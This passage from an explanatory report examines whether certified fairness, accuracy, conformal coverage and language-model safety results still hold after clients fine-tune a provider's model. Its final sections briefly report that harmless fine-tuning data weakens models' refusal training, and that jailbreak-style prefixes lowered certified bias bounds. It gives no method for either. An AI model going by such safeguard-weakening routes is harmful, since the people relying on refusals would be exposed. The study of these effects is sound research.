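3. Average the resulting limits over a further fresh sample, and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, as for certified accuracy.

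The encoder is a decision tree, and everyone in the same leaf gets the same representation. Ordinary decision trees use splits that separate people with different outcomes. FARE also favors splits that keep the two groups mixed within each leaf, and the provider chooses how much weight to give each aim.

### What the limit costs

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on health records, predicting a measure of patients' other illnesses and comparing patients on either side of age 60. With one encoder, the head they trained was 79.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 26.2 points, while the certified limit on the gap was 39.1. They then trained 24 other heads of various kinds on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every head's gap stayed below 39.1. The certificate held, but a limit this high still allowed a gap of 26 points, which is hardly fair.

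The table shows the trade-off on Californian census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and the groups are men and women. A model that always predicted the more common answer would be right about 64% of the time.

| Encoder's priority | Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |
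| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 points | 8.2 points |
| Balance | 8 | 80.0% | 5.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

The last two encoders have almost the same measured gap, but the more accurate one has a limit nearly three times as high. It divides people into more and smaller cells, so a head built to discriminate can produce a larger gap, and the shares are harder to estimate. A provider that tested only one ordinary head would not notice the difference in limits.

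Certified fairness can reduce accuracy more when the client's task is new. Jovanović and colleagues reused the health encoders for five tasks that the encoders had not been trained on. On one of these tasks, accuracy was 69.5% using an encoder with a limit of 12 points and 74.4% using one with a limit of 55 points. A rival method with no certificate reached 78.3% while keeping its measured gap below 20 points.

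Trees also suit tables of data better than text or images. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) uses neural encoders instead. The provider chooses the largest acceptable gap, and the method either returns an encoder that keeps the gap within that limit, with a stated confidence, or reports that it found none. To do this, it bounds the mutual information between representation and group, which measures how much one reveals about the other. When mutual information is low, the gap must also be small.

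This bound is very conservative. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 20 points on a standard income dataset required keeping mutual information below about 0.0044. The resulting models had gaps near zero but predicted income rather poorly. In further tests with a stricter maximum of 8 points, Luo and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.32, more than 70 times higher. The gap exceeded 8 points in at most a tenth of runs, but they acknowledge that the method had lost its formal guarantee. Even with the strict threshold, the guarantee assumes that every client's applicants come from the same population as the provider's data.

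### When the client has different applicants

The lender's applicants may be distributed differently across the three cells. Suppose the proportions are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the lender's group 0 and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for its group 1. The larger proportions in each cell now add up to 1.4, so BA(h*) is 0.7 and the parity gap can reach 40 points. A head that approves only people in the first cell has a gap of 10 points among the provider's applicants and 40 among the lender's, although neither the encoder nor the head has changed.

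How much a head's gap can grow depends on how far each group has shifted between cells. In the example, 20% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 would have to change cells to turn the provider's proportions into the lender's. A group's approval rate cannot change by more than the share of the group that moves, so no head's gap can grow by more than 30 points, and the gap in the example grew by exactly that much. A provider could therefore offer a weaker certificate that covers clients whose groups have shifted by no more than a stated amount.

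The relative size of the groups doesn't affect the limit. If the lender had twice as many applicants from group 1, in the same proportions across the cells, the limit would still be 10 points.

No useful encoder can guarantee parity if there is no limit on the shift. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any set of people divided into two non-empty groups and any head that doesn't make the same decision for everyone. Such a head must approve some people in one group and refuse some in the other. If half the population is drawn from those approved people and half from those refused people, the parity gap is 100 percentage points. Only an encoder that gives everyone the same representation avoids this, and it is useless for prediction.

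The theorem means that a provider cannot promise a small gap without knowing something about the client's population. It does not imply that gaps will usually be large, because real lenders will rarely have such extreme applicants.

Equalised odds is harder to guarantee, because it also depends on what the client is predicting. Suppose an encoder lets one client predict perfectly who would repay a car loan, and another predict perfectly who would repay a mortgage. A car lender could misuse the mortgage head to decide who gets a car loan. If 70% of the people who would repay a car loan in one group would also repay a mortgage, but only 50% in the other, the lender would approve them at those unequal rates and violate equalised odds.

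Lechner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their result applies to two tasks that cover the same population but have different correct answers for some share of people. In at least one task, the groups must also have different success rates, such as different repayment rates. No encoder can then allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and ensure that every possible head satisfies equalised odds for both. If an encoder allows perfect accuracy on both, a client can take a head that gives the correct answers to one task and use it for the other. The two heads used this way can both satisfy equalised odds only if the groups' success rates are equal on both tasks.

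The theorem needs an exception for when the second task is the exact reverse of the first, such as predicting default instead of repayment. In that case, an encoder that outputs only the correct answer meets all the conditions. The theorem also requires perfect accuracy and fairness for even the most hostile head, so it doesn't establish how well an encoder can do with moderately accurate clients who aren't trying to discriminate.

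These theorems are consistent with FARE. Jovanović and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the population, but their sample has to come from the population that the certificate covers. To certify equalised odds, they run the procedure separately on people with each outcome, which requires the correct labels for the client's task. Lechner and colleagues likewise attribute the success that many papers report with fair representations to the designers' access to the population, and where necessary the labels, on which they judged fairness.

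A lender can therefore restore the parity certificate without retraining, by counting how many of its own applicants from each group fall into each of the provider's cells and recalculating the limit. The lender needs to know each applicant's group and, for equalised odds, who repaid. A small sample will give a looser limit. Jovanović and colleagues briefly tested a mild shift by training an encoder on Californian data from 2015 and evaluating it on data from 2016, and found somewhat worse results.

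### A certificate for each applicant

A certificate of individual fairness does not depend on the population. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, divide the proof between the provider and the client:

1. The provider takes an applicant with representation z, considers everyone who counts as similar to that applicant, and calculates the greatest distance, ε, between z and any of their representations. Distance here means the largest difference in any one coordinate.
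2. The client proves that its head makes the same decision at every point within ε of z.

Everyone similar to the applicant then gets the same decision. The client's part is an ordinary robustness proof for the head, which the client can do without knowing how similarity is defined or seeing the original application.

Suppose an applicant's representation is (0.6, 0.2) and ε is 0.1. The lender's head approves applicants when 2z₁ + z₂ − 1 is positive, and this applicant scores 0.4. Changing each coordinate by up to 0.1 can move the score by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so the approval is certified. If retraining changes the head to 3z₁ + 3z₂ − 2, the applicant still scores 0.4, but the score can now move by up to 0.6, so the approval is no longer certified. The provider's ε is still correct because the encoder has not changed, so only the client has to repeat its part of the certification.

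Ruoss and colleagues train the encoder to place similar people close together, and train the head to be robust. They compare this with ordinary training on several datasets, using several definitions of similarity. The table shows results for a definition that allows small differences in numerical attributes and any difference in certain categorical attributes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → fair training | Share of people with a certificate, ordinary → fair training |
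|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 83.3% → 81.3% | 47.5% → 97.6% |
| Health | 80.7% → 80.7% | 24.7% → 97.3% |
| German (credit) | 76.0% → 70.0% | 68.0% → 95.5% |
| Crime | 84.4% → 81.5% | 6.2% → 63.3% |
| Law School | 84.4% → 84.5% | 11.6% → 28.9% |

Accuracy usually fell only slightly, though it fell six points on the credit data. Results were worst on Law School, partly because training there gave fairness little weight. The method also worked when clients used the health encoder for five new tasks, certifying fairness for between 86.1% and 98.4% of people. Certification averaged 1.23 seconds or less per person, but the networks were very small, with at most 20 neurons in the encoder's hidden layer.

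New applicants need their own value of ε, which the provider must calculate or give the client the means to calculate. A certified model can still treat everyone badly, because a model that treats everyone equally badly is individually fair, as Ruoss and colleagues point out. Certificates based on a biased definition of similarity also have little value.

### When only the original model was fair

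A provider might check that its finished model makes fair decisions without establishing a limit for its encoder. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, show that this check gives little protection, even when the client trains only the last layer. They trained a small network on 60% of the Adult income data, with a penalty for unequal outcomes between men and women, and then fine-tuned the last layer on the remaining 40%.

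| Strength of parity penalty in original training | Parity gap before fine-tuning | Parity gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 points | 17.1 points |
| 0.5 | 4.7 points | 17.3 points |
| 0.9 | 3.1 points | 17.2 points |

After fine-tuning, the gap was about 17 points however fair the original model was, not far below the 19.2 points of a model trained without any penalty. When the penalties were for violating equalised odds instead, the strongest reduced the gap, measured as the sum of the two differences, to 0.8 points, but fine-tuning raised it to 18.6. It is unclear whether Zhang and Zhou used their own method for reducing bias in these runs. If they did, ordinary fine-tuning might have increased the gaps more.

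This probably happened because the encoder still carried information about sex, or about things correlated with it, which the original head had learned not to use. The new head was trained without the parity penalty. For the model with the strongest penalty, prediction error fell from 20.2% to 17.1% during fine-tuning, so the client would have seen an improvement. If the encoder had been certified to limit the gap to 5 points, no head could have produced a 17-point gap on the same population.

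### When the client fine-tunes the encoder

Once a client changes the encoder, the provider's limit no longer applies, because it was based on how the groups were distributed over the old representations. The client's model can also use the whole application again. If the encoder is flexible enough, the new limit is 2·BA − 1, where BA is the score of the best guesser of group membership who can read the original application. Details such as occupation and postcode may reveal a lot to that guesser. Nobody has a general guarantee for this case, but several experiments have tested how much of the provider's work survives.

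Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to reduce a language model's bias once, so that clients would not have to. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on one task with measures to reduce bias. They then replaced the model's head and fine-tuned the whole model on another dataset without any such measures.

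One task was to detect hate speech. Models often flag harmless sentences, such as "I am a Muslim", because the sentences mention a group. The table's bias score measures how far the false-alarm rate for sentences with a given group term differs from the overall rate, summed over many terms, so lower is better. The provider's data came from one of two sites, Gab (a social network) or Stormfront (a white supremacist forum), and the client's data came from the other.

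| How the client's model was trained | Bias score, client using Gab | Bias score, client using Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from RoBERTa | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| From the provider's model, with no bias reduction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| From the provider's model, with bias reduction by the provider | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Directly from RoBERTa, with bias reduction by the client | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The provider's bias reduction seems to have helped, but most of the improvement over direct training also appeared when the provider had not tried to reduce bias. The scores fell further with it, from 14.0 to 12.2 and from 8.3 to 6.9, but these drops are smaller than the variation between training runs. The effect was clearer when the provider and client used different halves of the Gab data, where the score was 17.7 without the provider's bias reduction and 10.0 with it. In every case, bias would have fallen much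 more if the client had reduced it itself.

Starting from the provider's model sometimes left the client with a more biased model than starting from RoBERTa. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the performance gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that defy them was 8.0 points when the client started from RoBERTa, 10.5 points from a provider's model without bias reduction, and 9.3 points from one with it. Attempts to reduce several kinds of bias in one model gave mixed results, and some training runs failed.

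Freezing the encoder did not reliably preserve the benefit either. It lowered the bias score from 12.2 to 7.8 for the client using Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 for the client using Stormfront. The Stormfront model with a frozen encoder also correctly classified only 65% of harmless news sentences that mentioned a group, compared with 81% after full fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues suggest that a head with a less adaptable encoder relies on simple but misleading cues. Their encoders had no certified limit to prevent this. Jin and colleagues say that their method offers no guarantee and that clients may still need to evaluate bias themselves.

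### Bias that clients inherit

Unwanted properties of the original model can survive in the same way. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a linear model. Training the model on an example x changes its weights by a multiple of x, so if a feature is zero in all of the client's examples, its weight stays the same however long the client trains.

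Suppose the provider's loan model subtracts 2 points from anyone who applies by post, and the lender fine-tunes it on online applications only. The penalty stays at exactly 2, and the lender's tests on online applicants will not detect it. If the lender later accepts applications by post and one group uses the post more, the penalty will widen the gap between the groups.

To test this in neural networks, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network on them, and fine-tuned it on other image datasets. Adding the square to a new image could then change the fine-tuned network's answer, even though the square had never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The effect was stronger when they fine-tuned only the last layer, but it also occurred when they fine-tuned the whole network. Its strength did not depend on how often the square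 had appeared in the original training data.

They then tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to images of every class in the client's data. This worked when they fine-tuned all the layers, but not fully when they fine-tuned only the last one. They also tested a social bias by training a network to judge whether faces were old or young, using data with too many old men and young women. They then trained a new last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age, but the model was still more likely to judge men old and women young.

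Biases can also transfer when nobody has planted or exaggerated them in the data. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues found that yellow circles still affected such a network's predictions after it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls. The circles had no such effect on a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

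### Bias that the client's data overwrites

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more encouraging conclusion. They trained one network to classify faces by gender, so that it would rely heavily on gendered features, and others to recognise less gendered attributes, such as hats. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 new attributes, and compared the false-positive rates for women and men. Equality of these rates is one of the two conditions for equalised odds.

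For seven of the 11 attributes, the network that started with gendered features ended up no more biased than the others. It was more biased for the remaining four, including earrings and bags under the eyes. Inherited bias was more likely when an attribute was strongly correlated with gender or harder to recognise than gender. More data reduced this inherited bias, and the networks became equally biased at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

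The client can also choose its data to counteract a bias. In one test by Wang and Russakovsky, only 20% of the people with eye bags were women, and the false-positive rates for women and men differed by 46 points. When they raised the share of women among the training examples with eye bags to 30%, without changing the test data, the difference fell to 27 points with no loss of predictive performance. At 40%, it fell to 5 points, with a small loss. Reweighting existing images also helped, but less than collecting new ones.

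These are improvements in measured bias, and networks with the same level of bias can still be unfair. Full fine-tuning can remove the influence of the provider's bias, but the model can learn a similar bias from the client's data.

The provider's choices can also restrict what a client can achieve. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) used theory and experiments to study models that one organisation trains and another adapts. They found that making the original model fair changes the trade-off between performance and fairness for the adapted model, even when the two organisations define fairness differently.

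For example, suppose a provider removes all information about group from its encoder, which forces every head to approve equal shares of men and women. If half the applicants are men and half are women, and 80% of the men and 60% of the women would repay, any head must be wrong about at least 10% of applicants. Perfect predictions would in principle satisfy equalised odds, but a lender that wants equalised odds cannot make perfect predictions with this encoder. Hopkins and colleagues note that a client may be unable to reverse such a choice without changing supplier.

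### Why both sets of findings can be right

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. Freezing explains why balanced data failed to remove the bias in some of those experiments, since a new head can only reweight what the encoder provides. But the content of the client's data also matters, because the yellow square still had an effect after every layer was fine-tuned on data that never contained it.

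| What the client trains | What the client's data contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Examples that counteract the bias | Some bias remains (Salman and colleagues) |
| All layers | Examples that counteract the bias | The planted bias disappears (Salman and colleagues); differences between women and men shrink (Wang and Russakovsky) |
| All layers | No examples of the relevant feature | Some bias remains (Salman and colleagues) |
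| All layers | The client's usual examples, with no measures against bias | Part of the provider's bias reduction sometimes remains (Jin and colleagues) |
| Last layer only | The client's usual examples, with no fairness penalty | The original model's fairness disappears (Zhang and Zhou) |

Fine-tuning mainly changes the behaviour that affects the model's errors on the client's data. If group membership helps to predict the outcomes in that data, training pushes the model to use it, which can undo the provider's work on fairness. If the data contains enough examples that contradict a bias, training can remove it. The model's original behaviour, whether fair or biased, tends to persist where changing it would not reduce those errors.

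The studies also measured bias on different inputs. Wang and Russakovsky looked at errors on images like the client's own, while Salman and colleagues often tested features missing from the client's data. A model could pass the first kind of test and fail the second, as the loan model with its hidden penalty for postal applications would.

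## What happens to a guarantee of accuracy?

A certificate of accuracy is a test score minus the margin from Hoeffding's inequality. If a loan model is right about 95% of 10,000 test applicants, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points, so the certified accuracy is at least 93.8%. With the same score on 1,000 applicants, the certified minimum is only 91.1%. Halving the margin requires four times as many applicants with known outcomes.

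The inequality requires the test applicants to be drawn independently and at random from the population. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that this rules out picking them by any rule of thumb. The developer must also have finished the model without using those applicants. The 93.8% guarantee therefore no longer applies once a client fine-tunes the model or uses it on a different population. If the provider has published its test cases and the client trains on them, even a new score on those cases is worthless as evidence of accuracy.

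A client can also make a test set less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many labelled cases are needed to allow for this. Measuring one version's accuracy to within 5 points, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, takes 1,843. If a developer submits 32 versions and learns each time whether the version passed, the same precision takes 6,279. The larger number allows for all 2³² possible sequences of passes and failures, since the developer's next version could depend on any of them.

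The client can get a new certificate by testing the fine-tuned model on fresh labelled cases from its own population. This is slow for a lender, because it may take years to find out whether a borrower repays a loan.

### Comparing the old and new models without labels

The new model can be wrong where the old one was right only if the two give different answers. On the same population, therefore,

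accuracy of new model ≥ accuracy of old model − share of cases on which they disagree.

Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so the lender can do it on the day it finishes fine-tuning. It runs both models on the same applications and counts how often their answers differ. If the old model is right at least 93.8% of the time and the two disagree on at most 3% of cases, the new model is right at least 90.8% of the time.

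The 3% usually comes from a sample too, so it needs its own margin. Suppose the models disagree on 1.8% of 10,000 applicants from the provider's population, none of whom the lender used for fine-tuning. Adding a margin of 1.2 points gives a limit of 3%, with 95% confidence. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed accuracy of 90.8%, which depends on both, holds with only 90% confidence. To have 95% confidence in the guarantee, the lender needs 97.5% confidence in each limit. Both margins then widen to 1.4 points, and the guaranteed accuracy falls to 90.5%.

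The bound is pessimistic because it counts every disagreement as a new mistake. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) describes a language model whose accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 46.2% to 39.7% after fine-tuning. The model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of the problems, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 2.6%. The two versions therefore disagreed on at least 11.7% of the problems, and the bound would have guaranteed an accuracy of no more than 34.5%.

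A client that can label a few cases can estimate the change in accuracy more precisely. As Renggli and colleagues point out, only the cases on which the models disagree need labels, because the others cannot affect the difference in accuracy. When the two loan models disagree about an applicant, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 300 of 10,000 applicants, and the new model is right on about 180 of those and the old one on about 120, accuracy on the sample has risen by 0.6 points. Low disagreement also narrows the margin of error, because most cases contribute a difference of zero. Comparing 32 versions to within one point would require 267,385 test cases, but Renggli and colleagues reduced this to about 29,000 by assuming that successive versions disagree on at most 10% of cases.

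None of this extends the guarantee to a new population. In the earlier example, the same weights were right for 87% of the provider's applicants and 72% of the lender's. If fine-tuning changes 3% of decisions on the lender's applicants, the new model is right for at least 69% of them. But the lender can calculate this only if it knows the 72% figure, which requires labels, and it could use those labels to test the new model directly. Subtracting the share of decisions changed among its own applicants from the provider's 93.8% would be meaningless, because the two figures describe different populations.

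### Gains on one task, losses on others

Training a model on new data can destroy abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A lender that fine-tunes a model on young applicants may make it better at judging them but worse at judging older ones, and tests on young applicants will not reveal the decline.

Most of the recent measurements come from language models. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on several tasks and tracked its average score on nine other abilities, including programming, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of examples per step.

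| New task | Basis for choosing the settings | Gain on the new task | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | Gain and loss together | 34.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Chemistry questions | Gain alone | 36.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Bar exam questions | Gain and loss together | 23.3 points | 9.9 points |
| Bar exam questions | Largest gain with a loss of at most 2 points in validation | 7.3 points | About 2 points or less |

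For chemistry, the settings that added the last 2.2 points also lowered performance elsewhere by 7.1 points. A client that tested only chemistry would have chosen those settings. For the bar exam, ordinary fine-tuning could not avoid the trade-off between gains on the exam and losses elsewhere.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign during training, but neither the error on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones. A client therefore can't infer from a small change in the weights that the old accuracy has survived. The client has to run the old tests again, unless the provider has certified a whole region of weights in advance.

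Fine-tuned models that people already use can show much larger losses. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models, including 16 popular downloads for mathematics or programming, with their originals. The mathematics models' average score on a competition exam rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, but their success at following instructions such as formatting rules fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. The average loss across all the tests of general ability was 33.2 points. The other three models, which Tang and colleagues trained themselves, estimated the nutritional content of meals. After fine-tuning, the share of non-food inputs that these models recognised as unrelated to food fell from 98.8% to 22.6%, and one model answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate.

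Tang and colleagues recovered most of the losses by showing the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which then wrote the final reply. This kept 92% of the gains on average and left the original weights unchanged. However, it doesn't preserve a certificate of accuracy, because the provider tested the original model on inputs that didn't include another model's answer.

Average scores can hide forgetting. If a model forgets 5% of the answers it knew and learns another 5%, its accuracy is unchanged, but anyone who relied on the forgotten answers is worse off. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) therefore counts how many individual answers went from right to wrong, and corrects for lucky guesses. A model that scores 70% on questions with four options probably got about 10% of them right by guessing. If it guesses afresh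 after fine-tuning, it will get three in four of those wrong, so about 7.5% of all its answers will go from right to wrong even though it has forgotten nothing. The paper's formula subtracts only 3 points in this case, so it can still overstate forgetting. After this correction, forgetting was low to moderate in most of the nearly 30 combinations of model and training examined, though it was often higher for questions about culture and factual knowledge.

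Some apparent gains in accuracy come from changes in the format of the answers. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning raised one model's score on a general-knowledge test by 16.2 points. The scoring program failed to read 40.7% of the original model's answers and 2.0% of the fine-tuned model's, which explains most of the gain.

### Guarantees for sets of answers

Some models output a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. This rate is the coverage, and the usual way to guarantee it is conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure:

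1. Collect n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. For each new case, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

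With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest calibration score, because 1,001 × 0.9 is 900.9, which is rounded up. If a new case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions when ranked with the calibration scores. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore at least 901/1,001, which is just over 90%.

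The argument works for any model, however bad. A poor model produces larger sets, and a loan model that had learned nothing would have to output "repay or default" for most applicants.

The threshold does depend on the model. Suppose it is 0.75, so that the set includes any outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%. For an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying and a 30% chance of defaulting, the set contains both outcomes, and the lender sends the case to a human reviewer. Fine-tuning then makes the model overconfident, and it puts the chances at 90% and 10%. Its best guess is still "repay", so its accuracy is the same, but under the old threshold "default" drops out of the set. If 30% of such applicants default, the set now omits the true outcome for 30% of them. Recomputing the threshold with the new model might raise it to 0.92, which would bring "default" back.

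In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured this effect by fine-tuning five language models on one task after another while keeping the old thresholds. On average, coverage of the earlier tasks fell by 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. In the worst case, coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points of the original. Mixing some old examples into the new training data limited one model's accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but its coverage still fell by 22.8.

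One of their most striking examples is weaker than it looks, because the model tested had little accuracy to lose. A single round of unrelated fine-tuning cut this small model's coverage on a language test from 87% to 34%, with almost no change in accuracy. But the model had started with 30% accuracy on questions with three possible answers, which is no better than guessing.

Shihab and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage is at most the sum of two terms, one for the change in the model and one for the change in the population. The second term can be large even if nobody changes the weights. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, at a target coverage of 90%. Actual coverage was between 80% and 98% on patients from the original dataset, and between 21% and 25% on patients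 from another dataset.

Fresh calibration cases fix both problems, as long as the client draws them from its own population and scores them with the fine-tuned model. The calibration cases and the new applicants then come from the same population and go through the same fixed model, so the argument about positions applies again. In the hardest series of tasks for one model, recalibrating with 200 cases per task reduced the loss of coverage from 33.1 points to 1.8, and 1,000 cases reduced it to 0.6.

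A lender with too few labelled cases might combine them with the provider's and compute one threshold from the whole pool. The 90% guarantee would then hold only for the pool as a whole, and the rate could be 97% for the provider's applicants and 83% for the lender's. In the same experiment, pooling all the tasks left a loss of 5.6 points.

Using the fine-tuning cases again for calibration also fails. The model has already learned from them, so their scores are too low, and so is the threshold. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) found in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* that this broke the coverage guarantee for models that classify medical images. Their alternative uses the same few cases for both fine-tuning and calibration without losing the guarantee. For each new image, they try every possible diagnosis. They add the image to the training cases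 with that diagnosis, refit the last layer, and keep the diagnosis if the image's score is in line with the others. The new image and the training cases then influence the model in the same way, so their scores are comparable. Refitting once per diagnosis for every image would normally be too slow, so they calculate the last layer with a simple formula instead of training it.

Even a correct recalibration guarantees 90% coverage only on average over the possible calibration samples. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the coverage from any one sample follows a Beta distribution. Its standard deviation is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 cases and about 2 with 200, so an auditor who repeats the calibration on new cases should expect a slightly different result. A lender that wants 95% confidence in at least 90% coverage can use roughly the 916th smallest score from the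 same 1,000 cases instead of the 901st, which makes the prediction sets somewhat larger.

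## What do tests of fine-tuned language models show?

Most assurances about large language models are benchmark results. A developer gives the model a fixed list of prompts, and people or another model judge the answers. Suppose the lender also fine-tunes a language model to answer customers' questions, and the provider reports that the original refused 98% of the harmful requests on a benchmark, such as requests for help with forging a payslip. The provider measured that figure on the old weights and those prompts. The prompts were not a random sample of customers' messages, so Hoeffding's inequality can't turn the figure into a guarantee about how the model will respond to customers.

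### High-confidence bounds on a model's answers

A few properties of language models do have certificates, but only statistical ones. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains why proofs are out of reach. Tools that analyse a network's weights become too slow and imprecise on models of this size, and many providers keep the weights secret. Any language model will also fail on some prompts, so it is more useful to know how often it fails. A certifier therefore defines a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples from it, and bounds the probability of an acceptable answer. Researchers have done this for bias, reading comprehension, harmful answers in long conversations, and the choice of tools by AI agents.

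Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, start with two prompts that differ only in a group term, such as "man" and "woman". They add the same random prefix to both and use a bias detector to compare the model's two answers. After 50 trials with different prefixes, they compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability of unbiased answers. Even a model with no biased answers gets a lower bound of only about 0.93, because a model that was unbiased 93% of the time would still pass all 50 trials about once in 40 attempts.

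The result depends heavily on the prefixes. On prompts about professions, the language model Mistral-7B gave unbiased answers every time without a prefix. With prefixes of random words and symbols, its average lower and upper bounds were 0.92 and 1.0. With prefixes built from known tricks for getting around safety training, they fell to 0.22 and 0.42. The bounds also depend on the bias detector, which agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases, and the 95% confidence level does not account for the detector's mistakes.

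Other certificates cover a single prompt. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time. If a client draws 1,000 answers to one prompt and none is harmful, it can be 99% confident that the chance of a harmful answer is at most about 0.5%. But the lower bound is zero, so the client cannot tell a rare danger from no danger. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) improves the lower bound by searching for harmful answers. The probability of any particular answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its successive words or parts of words. The sum of these probabilities for the harmful answers found cannot exceed the true probability of harm, however the search was done. A client can use this bound to prove that a model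 is sometimes harmful, but not that it is safe.

Randomised smoothing also extends to text. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, uses it to certify robustness to small changes in a prompt, such as swapping words for synonyms. This can take a lot of computation. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), each configuration covered 50 prompts with a million samples per prompt, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

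Each of these bounds applies to one set of weights. Researchers have certified regions of weights for small heads trained on a language model's embeddings, but a client who fine-tunes the language model itself changes the embeddings the head receives. Computing a bias certificate takes a minute or two and requires only query access to the model, so the lender could recompute the certificates after fine-tuning. Most of the evidence on fine-tuned language models comes from benchmarks.

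### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Providers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could accidentally weaken this safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with suitable answers. People can also fine-tune a model deliberately to remove its safeguards, but a well-meaning client may weaken them without realising it.

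Fraser and colleagues tested how stable this effect is. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets after removing all questions about safety. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, and saved the weights after each of five passes through the data. Including a control experiment, they tested 150 checkpoints with 440 harmful requests each and used a judge model to record how often the answers gave substantial help.

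The fine-tuned models helped with harmful requests substantially more often than the originals in every combination of model and data, but the size of the increase was less consistent. After four passes through Dolly, Llama's score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. A provider that tests a fine-tuning recipe once therefore does not know what score a client will get with the same recipe. Scores also varied between repeated tests of one checkpoint because the model's responses were sampled at random. In one case, a request for racist abuse produced a rebuke the first time and the requested abuse when it was repeated.

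In the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones Llama had generated, then fine-tuned Llama on them with the same method. The resulting versions were much less harmful than those trained on human-written answers, and one was briefly safer than the original model. This suggests that most of the damage comes from new content or style in the training data rather than from the fine-tuning procedure itself. Fine-tuning may therefore be less risky for a client whose data closely resembles what the model would have written, although the experiment covered only one small model.

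A higher score does not always mean more dangerous answers. When asked for insults about a relative's politics, one fine-tuned Llama wrote a bland sentence about the economy. The judge counted this as helping, but a separate toxicity detector scored it only 0.04 out of 1.

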